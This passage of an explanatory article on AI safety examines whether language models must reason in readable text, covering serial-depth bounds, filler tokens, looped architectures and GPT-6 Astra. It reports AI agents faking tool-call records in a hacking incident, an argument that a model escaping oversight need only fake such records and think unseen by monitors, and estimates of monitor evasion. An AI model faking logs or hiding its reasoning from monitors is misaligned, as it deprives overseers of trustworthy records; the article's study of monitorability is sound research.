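A later comparison found the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program on the Gemma 4 family and counted 21,235 serial steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. The higher figure is inflated because the program counts the steps the model's code takes to sort tokens by expert for batch processing and then restore their original order. This sorting saves time but doesn't change the result. Neither comparison settles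 whether mixture-of-experts models are deeper or shallower.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth also depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to the user's judgement. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, and whether training pushed that information towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues propose fixed criteria instead, under which a stage of the computation is "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

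- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that stage. This can include code and images as well as prose.
- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from this early training, apart from a few markers with a clear function. Developers may not add a private vocabulary or pass on vectors or blends of several tokens.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own internal vectors.

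So although training sends corrections backwards through a model's internal vectors, it must not send them backwards through the tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows this rule because it treats each token as a finished choice.

These criteria concern how developers built the model, so they don't guarantee that anyone can read what it writes. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the measured depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because developers can calculate the depth before they train a model, and they also recommend testing directly how well people can monitor the chain. In the argument from architecture, their measure therefore bears on the fourth premise, that long computations must pass through tokens, but it can't establish the fifth, that the tokens are readable.

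### Why different counts don't compare

Sheffield and colleagues also use different circuits. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. They prefer this fixed maximum to a limit that is "polynomial in S" because such a limit has a definite meaning only for a family of networks of growing size.

With such powerful gates, several operations can merge into one. The small network above has a depth of 9 by the first method but 1 by this one, because a single gate can compute any function of the network's one input. In Gemma 3 1B, two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, and the circuit can calculate some normalisation factors in parallel with other work. The 22 layers with a short window then take 73 steps each, the 4 layers that cover the whole context take 79 each, and producing the token at the end takes 32, for a total of 22 ×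 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

A much coarser count appears in Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* It includes only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, with two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward network. For Gemma 3 1B, the different methods give:

| What the method counts | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|
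| Layers | 26 |
| Heavy operations | 104 |
| Gates on 32-bit numbers, by hand | 1,954 |
| Arithmetic gates, by hand | 4,490 |
| Arithmetic gates, by program | 5,728 |

Every row describes the same model, so two published figures may differ only because they used different methods. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies that keep their models' designs secret report the models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

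### How depth has grown

For a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of d numbers and a context of T tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a million tokens of context would have a depth of about 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the vectors would add only 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers would add 9,300.

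By this method, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters that a model uses for each token. If developers keep increasing that number with the square root of training computation, as a well-known study of scaling recommends, depth will grow with the eighth root of training computation. If training computation also keeps growing about fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more text.

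DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, takes unusually many serial steps for its number of layers, largely because of a routine that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. It runs twice in each of 61 layers and takes 100 steps each time, for a total of 12,200. The routine has no learned weights and handles too little information to carry hidden reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high count as a flaw in their definition of depth.

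Companies don't publish the depth of their closed models. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any of these models had more than twice the depth of the deepest open ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, as Arike (2026) reports in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

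### Whether the bound is too loose

Even a correct bound of several thousand steps may be too loose to force models to write out any of their planning as text. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. In a comment that Arike quotes, Irving reports that the experts have so far agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is "very low". Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes this to mean hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations per token.

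Complexity theory gives good reason to take the objection seriously. The depth of a fast parallel algorithm may grow like any fixed power of log n. For a context of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so log² n is about 400 and log³ n is about 8,000. Such an algorithm could therefore use a circuit several thousand gates deep. P-complete problems are believed to have no such algorithm, but that belief is about how depth grows with n. It doesn't imply that any particular number of layers is too few for a million tokens. No known theorem shows that a planning problem of realistic size needs more than a hundred layers.

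But the objection defeats the third premise only if the plans that models write out could fit into one pass and training would find weights that carry them out within that pass. The lack of a theorem doesn't establish either condition. The premise can still be true of trained models, since even chess networks that look ahead within one pass play much better with a separate search.

Roger sets a far looser limit. An AI system counts as primarily using text if, while it generates an answer, no path of more than 100,000 heavy operations bypasses words and the whole answer takes at least a million such operations. One pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a similar model could run 250 passes in a row within the 100,000 limit without producing a readable word. By Roger's calculation, the human brain can perform 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds if a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal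 and fire, and people can plan a good deal in that time.

Roger proposed this threshold for a betting question about whether the first AI systems to greatly speed up AI research would think mainly in text. For that purpose, it only has to sort systems sensibly: GPT-4 writing 10,000 tokens qualifies, while an image generator that runs 100 layers a thousand times does not. The threshold would work as a limit on hidden planning only if every plan that matters took more than 100,000 heavy operations, and no result in complexity theory supports that. The argument from architecture requires only that many plans take more than the few hundred heavy operations in a single pass.

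Experiments may be a better guide than circuit theory to how much extra depth matters. Arike, who worked on one such study, cites its finding that models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to complete tasks twice as long without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The study measured a task's length by how long it takes a person. The result supports Irving's concern, but Arike warns that the experiments had several confounders and that the exact figure is uncertain. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates, also from performance without a chain of thought, that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a test called SHADE-Arena.

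A model may also need less hidden planning than these figures suggest. In a 2026 hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face, AI agents faked records of their tool calls, which are requests to outside programs. Arike argues that a model that wanted to escape oversight would only have to find a way to fake such records, not work out a complete plan in one pass. It could then do the rest of its thinking where monitors don't see it. Arike guesses that twice the depth of GPT-4 isn't enough to devise a robust way of doing this, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

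## Other reasons why written steps help

Current models may have enough layers for many of the problems on which they still write out their reasoning. So even when a chain of thought clearly improves a model's answers, a shortage of serial steps may not be the reason. The extra tokens could allow more parallel computation, or the written steps could be easier to learn than a direct answer. A model may also write a chain because it usually does, even on a problem it could have answered just as well without one.

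These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

| Why the model writes steps | Would meaningless tokens help as much? | Could the same network answer in one pass with other weights? | Would accuracy fall without the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks serial depth | No | No | Yes |
| It lacks room for parallel computation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steps are easier to learn | No | Yes | Yes |
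| Habit | Neither kind of token helps | Yes | No |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model, or even to the same problem.

### More parallel computation

Adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer tests the effect of extra room for computation alone. The dots are fixed in advance, so they can't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. The model can process them in the same forward pass as the question, so the longest chain of dependent steps still runs through the layers only once. But each dot has its own vector in every layer, which gives the model more places to compute and store results.

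Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that this extra width lets transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blank tokens solve all the problems in TC0 and no others. One such problem is checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of n numbers has about n³ ways to choose three positions, and the proof assigns a blank token to each, so the model can check them all at once. A list of 100 numbers needs a million blank tokens but no more layers than a list of ten. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that this result depends on numerical precision and the number of layers, but hardly on the type of attention or the width of the vectors.

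A model therefore can't use dots to track five cups through lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1, but it can do so with a chain of thought. For problems of limited size, though, width can partly replace depth. A model could work out the second step for every possible result of the first, then pick the right answer once it has the first result.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can be trained to use dots before its answer for computation. They gave small four-layer models a list of digit strings and asked whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, models that answered immediately got 66% right, close to chance, while models with dots before the answer got 100%. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair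 of strings, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes the triple.

In their other task, the model counted pairs that add up to zero, but the key for decoding the digits came only at the end of the input. Accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

The models learned to use filler only with suitable training data. On the three-string task, half of their training examples contained a written chain that listed the sum of every pair, which spelled out the parallel method. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. When later steps in the written chains depended on the results of earlier ones, eight of nine training runs failed to use the dots. Ordinary explanations usually have this serial form, so they are poor training for using filler to compute in parallel. Pfau and colleagues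 also cite two studies from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

Some later models do benefit without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, without any reasoning. The filler was a count from 1 to 300. Claude Opus 4.5 gave these results:

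| What came before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 45.2% |
| The problem and a promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| The problem and a count to 300 | 51.0% |
| The problem, written out five times | 51.2% |
| The model's own reasoning, with a budget of 12,000 tokens | 90.6% |

Promising filler in the prompt without supplying it made hardly any difference, so the improvement came from the filler tokens, not the wording of the prompt. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting. Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, no better than counting to 300.

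On this set of problems, filler gave about an eighth of the gain from real reasoning (5.8 points out of 45.4). Parallel computation therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the benefit. The figure could be too low, because nobody had trained the model to use filler well. Filler also affects models differently. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised the score to 68.3%.

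### Easier learning

Meaningless tokens provide only a small part of the benefit, so most of it must depend on what the model writes. Either a lack of serial depth or difficulty learning to answer directly would explain this. Parity and multiplication are good test cases for distinguishing the two explanations because both are in TC0, so neither should need much serial depth.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, point out that large language models often failed to count the r's in "strawberry" without a chain of thought, although the models were probably big enough to do so. To study this kind of failure, the researchers used a version of parity with secret positions. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s in k secret positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The positions stay the same throughout training,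 and the model has to discover them. If they are 1, 2 and 4, the secret bits of the string 01010 are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. A written chain gives the running parity after each secret bit: 0, 1, 0.

Wen and colleagues proved three things about a simplified transformer:

- With suitable weights, a single layer can compute the answer directly.
- If training shows only the strings and their answers, a transformer of limited size needs at least 2^(ck) examples, for some constant c > 0, to do better than guessing.
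- If training also shows the running parities, one layer can learn the task perfectly from a number of examples roughly proportional to n.

Learning to answer directly, without written steps, is hard because flipping any secret bit flips the answer. Any group of bits that leaves out even one secret bit is unrelated to the answer, so a model that has found 19 of 20 secret positions still does no better than chance. Training improves a network through small changes that each reduce its error, but finding only some of the positions doesn't reduce the error. With 20 secret positions among 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

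The running parities remove this difficulty by letting training find the secret positions separately instead of all at once. The secret bit at each step is 1 if the parity changes and 0 if it stays the same. Over many examples, only one position in the string always matches that bit, while every other position matches about half the time. The feed-forward network learns this correlation early in training. Attention then shifts towards that position until almost all its weight is there, and finally the network learns to combine the bit with the running parity.

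The exponential lower bound depends on limited memory. A program that stored about n examples could find the secret positions by solving a system of linear equations. The theorem covers networks that are too small to store that much and make only a fixed number of passes through the training data. The two results about what a single layer can compute and learn assume that k is smaller than n by a factor of roughly log⁴ n to log⁵ n.

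Wen and colleagues' experiments with standard transformers showed the same pattern. On strings of 100 bits, a one-layer model without written steps failed to learn even four secret positions from ten million examples. With written steps, it learned at every size they tried from 20 to 100 secret positions. They also trained networks with one to four layers on strings of 20 bits with six secret positions, going through the same 10,000 examples a thousand times. Almost all of these networks learned to answer perfectly without written steps, while a network trained with written steps needed only five passes. The networks therefore had enough depth to answer directly, and the written steps helped only by making a solution much easier to find.

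Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied how this advantage grows with the length of the chain. They assume that the same function generates every token, as in a real transformer. Learning a T-step process from final answers alone can take a number of examples proportional to V × T, where V (the VC dimension) measures the flexibility of the class of functions that the learner chooses from. If the learner sees every step, V × log T is enough. For a thousand steps, ignoring constants, this is about a hundredfold difference.

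But a network with a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, can represent only a finite class of functions. Joshi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to learn such a class need not grow with T, even if the learner doesn't see the chain. Seeing the chain can still greatly reduce the computation needed, because the learner can check each token separately instead of having to find weights that produce the right answer after T unseen steps.

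Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a recurrent network can efficiently learn any problem in P if the training data includes enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from questions and answers alone. They also tested transformers on computing the parity of the bits in a secret half of a string's positions. With 32-bit strings, a transformer learned the task easily from intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

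In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) trained a network without attention to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out the working. It did about as well as a transformer with nine times as many parameters that also wrote out its steps. Malach notes that multiplying large numbers was difficult even for GPT-4. Written steps make multiplication learnable for a simple network, but they also give it more computation, so this result doesn't separate the two effects as well as the parity experiments do.

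Malach also proved that even a linear predictor, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs before choosing a token, can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function from suitable chains. Such a predictor can't compute the parity of two bits in one step, so it needs the chains for computation as well as for training. Chains often help in both ways, because a step small enough to learn easily is usually also small enough for a few layers to compute.

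All these results assume that the training data contains good intermediate steps. This assumption fits learning from textbooks and worked solutions reasonably well, but reinforcement learning typically rewards only the final answer. The theorems therefore don't directly explain why reasoning models write longer chains as reinforcement learning continues. They may still explain why the models can write useful steps at all, since the models first learned from human explanations.

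The learning explanation weakens the premise that planning often needs more serial steps than one pass allows. A model might have enough layers to work out a plan in one pass and still write it down, because training has taught it the individual steps but not how to combine them in one pass. Adding layers wouldn't be enough to change this, since training would also have to find weights that use them.

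### Need and habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model can't do a task without reasoning aloud, and propensity, where it could but tends to reason aloud anyway. The distinction matters for people who monitor AI systems, because training a model to give shorter answers can remove reasoning that is only a habit, while losing necessary steps would also make the model less capable unless it acquired another way to do the work.

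The most direct test is to prevent a model from writing its steps and measure how much accuracy it loses. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did this with three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B). The models took five standard tests, with 800 questions from each except the programming test, which had 164. They had to answer directly in one condition, within 32 tokens on most tests, and could write up to 2,048 tokens in the other.

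| Test | Change in accuracy with written steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +53.9 to +68.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +55.4 to +67.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | +2.4 to +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 to +3.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −28.7 for Qwen-7B, +9.1 for Llama-8B, +23.2 for Qwen-32B |

Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. On problems with one calculation, Qwen-32B got 54.2% right when answering directly and 97.9% with written steps. On problems with seven or more, it got 7.1% and 92.9%, although there were only 14 of these. The gains stayed about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so the models weren't just recalling solutions they had seen.

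The large gains in mathematics rule out habit as the main reason models write out steps there, but they don't show that the models lacked serial depth. Kurtulush classes GSM8K as P-complete, but its creators say its problems take only two to eight steps. Any fixed number of additions and multiplications stays within TC0. Harder problems also need more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the need for more serial steps. Filler had only a small effect in Greenblatt's tests, so parallel computation is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

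The one-step problems are the best evidence that training is part of the reason written steps help. A model with 64 layers should have enough depth for a single calculation, but writing out steps still raised its accuracy by 44 points. Developers had trained these models to write out solutions, so the models may have had little practice at answering directly. That would also explain why the result differs from that of Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that written steps did little for one-step problems.

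Kurtulush had predicted that writing would add noise and lower scores on the knowledge tests, but the scores rose very slightly. Gains close to zero are what one would expect if the models write on these questions mainly out of habit. Kurtulush cites a 2025 analysis by Sprague and colleagues in which 95% of the gain from written reasoning on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. The models may also have seen many of the test questions in training, in which case they could recall the answers without reasoning.

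Written steps clearly hurt performance only in programming, where they cut Qwen-7B's score from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush does not explain this drop, and none of the explanations above predicts it. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens of code, so the test compared writing a program immediately with explaining it first. The smaller Qwen model also beat the larger one when both wrote code directly, which suggests that the format or the token limit affected the scores.

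Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that its answer is fixed before it finishes writing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal vectors at each point in its chain of thought. They did this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks by reinforcement learning.

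In one task, the models had to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. With one digit left to check, the probe's predictions were no better than chance. Right after the last digit, it gave the correct answer a probability of 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. A probe can miss information that a model stores in an unusual form, but this is less of a concern here because both models also did little better than chance when they had to answer directly. So the models were not writing out a justification for an answer they already had. Since parity is in TC0, the result is better explained by limits in what the models had learned than by a lack of serial depth.

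In general, the models encoded only a short stretch of their upcoming text. Even for the smaller model, which was good at the tasks, the probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues used this to let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident after five tokens. With a strict threshold, the model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity questions, and its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The skipped chains would have added almost no benefit, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that the model writes some chains out of habit. The true share of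 unnecessary chains is probably higher, since the method skips reasoning only when the probe is highly confident. In Kurtulush's tests, removing the chain from every MMLU question lowered scores by less than five points.

Habit can also make a useful chain longer than it needs to be. In Kurtulush's tests, the models wrote an average of 558 tokens for MATH problems with one equation and 839 for problems with seven or more, so the length grew much less than the number of equations. Xu and colleagues' smaller model was about as accurate overall as Qwen3-32B, but its chains were roughly 1,000 characters long, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3. The smaller model's training on these tasks accounts for some of the difference. Even so, much of what Qwen3 writes is probably unnecessary, even on tasks where it needs some written steps.

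## What changes when a model can loop or reason in hidden states

If models plan in text because a standard transformer has no other way to carry out long chains of serial steps, then a model that has another way should need less text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this prediction about recurrence, which would let a model do long serial computations in its internal vectors and so weaken the reason to expect it to think out loud. But the length of a model's written reasoning is, by itself, weak evidence of whether it can do such computations internally. A model that can might still write long chains it doesn't need, and a standard transformer might write less simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

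Until recently, researchers could check the prediction only on small experimental models. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers more than once for each token.

### Three other routes for serial steps

A recurrent network carries a vector from each position to the next within the same layer. Each new vector depends on the previous one, so every move along the text adds a serial step. In a transformer, information that moves to a later position also moves up a layer, so it soon reaches the top.

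A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it emits a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it takes as many serial steps as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. Information still moves between positions only through attention.

With a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token at the end of a pass. Each vector restarts at the bottom of the network, as a token would, but it carries far more information, and nothing ensures that people can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people can't, but mention that it may be possible to translate such vectors into tokens.

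In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens and C the number of continuous thoughts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give the formula for looping, but it follows from the one for standard transformers if each layer is counted once for every time it runs. The example has 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a million tokens.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows like | Example |
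|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 3,400 |
| Looped transformer, every layer run r times | rL(log T + log D) | 13,600 for r = 4 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 14 million |
| Continuous chain of thought | LC(log T + log D) | 34 million for C = 10,000 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A path through a recurrent network can move up at most L times and along the text at most T times, so the two numbers add. Each continuous thought takes a full pass through all the layers, so the numbers multiply. A transformer that loops a few times can do a similar amount of hidden serial work to a standard one, while recurrent networks and continuous thought allow thousands of times more.

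If a model can store vectors in a memory that lasts from one query to the next, its opaque serial depth has no bound in terms of L, D and T, because each query can build on the results of the last. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them in rounds. If people can read the drafts, its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however many rounds it takes.

### What loops can replace

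Loops and written steps both add serial computation, but they suit different problems. A loop can combine neighbouring swaps of cups in pairs, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds instead of a thousand written lines. It can also evaluate a whole level of a circuit in each round, while written steps need about one token per gate. Looping loses this advantage if each gate depends on the one before it.

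Written steps have two advantages over looping. Each token adds a position whose vectors stay available to later passes, so the model's working memory grows as it writes, whereas a loop rewrites the same vectors and adds no memory. The system also picks tokens partly at random, so a model can try different guesses on different attempts, while a loop normally arrives at the same result each time.

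The number of loops matters most. A transformer that always loops four times can do at most what a transformer four times as deep could do in one pass, so a single pass, loops included, still solves only problems in TC0. The extra depth might make some short chains of thought unnecessary, but it can't replace 10,000 tokens of working on a problem that needs them. The theorems about logarithmic depth apply if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. For P-complete problems, such as general planning under uncertainty, even that many loops is believed to be too few, and the model would need about as many loops as the computation has steps.

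### Why developers avoided recurrence

Long hidden chains of steps are slow to train. When a transformer trains on existing text, every token is already known, so it can process all positions at once, as long as no position needs another position's final vector first.

An ordinary transformer with eight layers predicts every token of a 4,096-token training passage in one pass, so the longest sequence of layers that must run one after another is eight. If the model runs its four middle layers 32 times, that sequence grows to 132 layers. If each position had to wait for the final vector of the previous one, the sequence would be 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 layers, and extra processors couldn't shorten it. Looping is a compromise because it lengthens training by a fixed factor that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

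In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, though they call this speculative. The reasoning is that an architecture that can process a long text in few serial steps is a shallow circuit, and shallow circuits can't solve serial problems.

State-space models, like recurrent networks, update a running summary at each token, but the updates are simple enough for hardware to combine them in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, whose paper supplied the cup example, proved that the usual versions stay within TC0, so they can't track five cups through lists of every length either, unless TC0 equals NC1. The same paper describes a richer update that makes the task possible, but the serial depth of training then grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so in this case the extra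 power reduces parallelism.

If the conjecture is right, the design described as "standard" in the fourth premise became standard less by accident than it seems. Developers needed to train on enormous amounts of text, which favoured designs with few serial steps per token, so the remaining steps had to happen in the generated text. The pressure to limit serial steps is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. The case against recurrence therefore weakens somewhat as developers spend more of their computation on reinforcement learning.

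### A looped model with 3.5 billion parameters

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment with many loops in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, heavily weighted towards code and mathematics. Two layers prepare the input, a core of four layers loops, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 loops, the model runs 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers in a row.

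The core starts from random vectors. Each loop takes the previous result and the prepared input, and repeating the input helps the results settle. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32, and was occasionally much higher, so that the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, training backpropagated through only the last few loops.

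Geiping and colleagues tested the finished model at four settings. The scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Guessing | Fewest loops | Second setting | Third setting | Most loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 25 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
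| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

On most of these tests, nearly all the improvement came before the last setting. Scores on school mathematics problems and programming tasks kept improving with more loops, as one would expect if these tasks need more serial steps. The low scores at the first setting are harder to interpret because the model had mostly trained with many more loops.

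With the most loops, the model slightly beat OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy and MMLU, although OLMo-7B has twice as many parameters and was trained on three times as many tokens. It scored ten points lower than OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, and a newer OLMo model scored 60.6% on MMLU. Loops can therefore replace some parameters, but they don't supply knowledge that the model never stored. Consistent with this, looping improved multi-step mathematics in other experiments but barely changed how much a model could memorise.

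A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and none of this shows that it writes less. The full-bandwidth transformer provides a more direct test. It feeds each position's final vector into the next position along with the chosen token. A one-billion-parameter base model with this design wrote shorter chains on competition mathematics, with the same accuracy or better. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the chains were no longer shorter. The base model's result agrees with the prediction, but the result after tuning suggests that training can lead a model to write more than its architecture requires.

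Several later looped models have used far fewer loops. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Arike lists four for Ouro and two for Loopie, which at 20 billion parameters was the largest openly described looped model. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought small gains while making training slower and less stable. Looping can also reduce training computation, which gives developers a reason to use it that is unrelated to long reasoning. In SMELT, a September 2026 design that runs the middle half of its layers twice, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given quality of prediction by an estimated 7% to 18%.

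A small number of loops limits hidden serial work only if information from a late loop can't reach an early loop at a later position. Whether it can depends on how the model stores the keys and values that later positions attend to. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points to a memory-saving option in the model of Geiping and colleagues. Suppose the model loops ten times per token but stores keys and values for only five loops, so that the sixth loop overwrites the first. At the next position, the first loop then reads what the sixth loop produced at the previous position. A computation can therefore continue from one position to the next without passing through the choice of a token. Its depth grows with the length of the text, much as in a continuous chain of thought, even though no token gets more than ten loops.

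### GPT-6 Astra

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reported on 3 September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. The technology publication The Information had broken the story earlier that week. Pachocki replied to The Information's story that OpenAI's frontier models, explicitly including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, and he promised more details of the architecture later. Arike guesses from the stated depth that Astra loops three or four times.

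OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, compared with earlier models, Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with reasoning switched off, when it writes nothing before its answer. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, so the model can't have moved its working into the visible answer. The card also reports that Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes writes almost none.

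Answering a multi-hop question takes several lookups in a row, each depending on the one before. One test gave Astra and Sol 24 multi-hop questions and puzzles and instructed them to give the answer as the first token. Each model answered 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

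One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport is named after the inventor, and the versions of the question differ in how they identify the city that the airport serves. Each row adds a lookup to the one above.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
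| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Another task was to name the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly all 20 times, and Sol never did. Both models failed every time to decode a message from one worked example of a cipher.

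The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the complete answers. But there were only 24 prompts, and 20 answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The drop from 100% to 20% also doesn't measure serial depth alone, because longer questions give the model more chances to miss a fact.

A much larger test gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of problems, again without written reasoning. Astra did at least as well on 33 of them, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher.

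| Problems answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

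The same analysis estimates how long a task can be, in the time people need for it, before a model working without writing succeeds only half the time. The estimate is about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, though Astra's figure is shaky. The standard calculation gave 2.5 hours because Astra scored so close to 100% on ten of the sets. The 15 to 40 minute estimate comes from adding ten imaginary sets of long problems and assuming Astra would score zero on them. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gives about 9 minutes.

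Baert tested serial calculation more narrowly. Each problem is a random list of short instructions, such as "b = b − d", that change the values of four variables, and the model must immediately give the final value of one of them. Astra handled lists about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Astra sometimes guessed the result from statistical regularities without doing every step, so Baert added versions that rule out the most obvious shortcuts. One of these versions uses only swaps and closely resembles the cup task. All the models did worse on the added versions, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as any other model tested could.

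### Looping and general ability as causes

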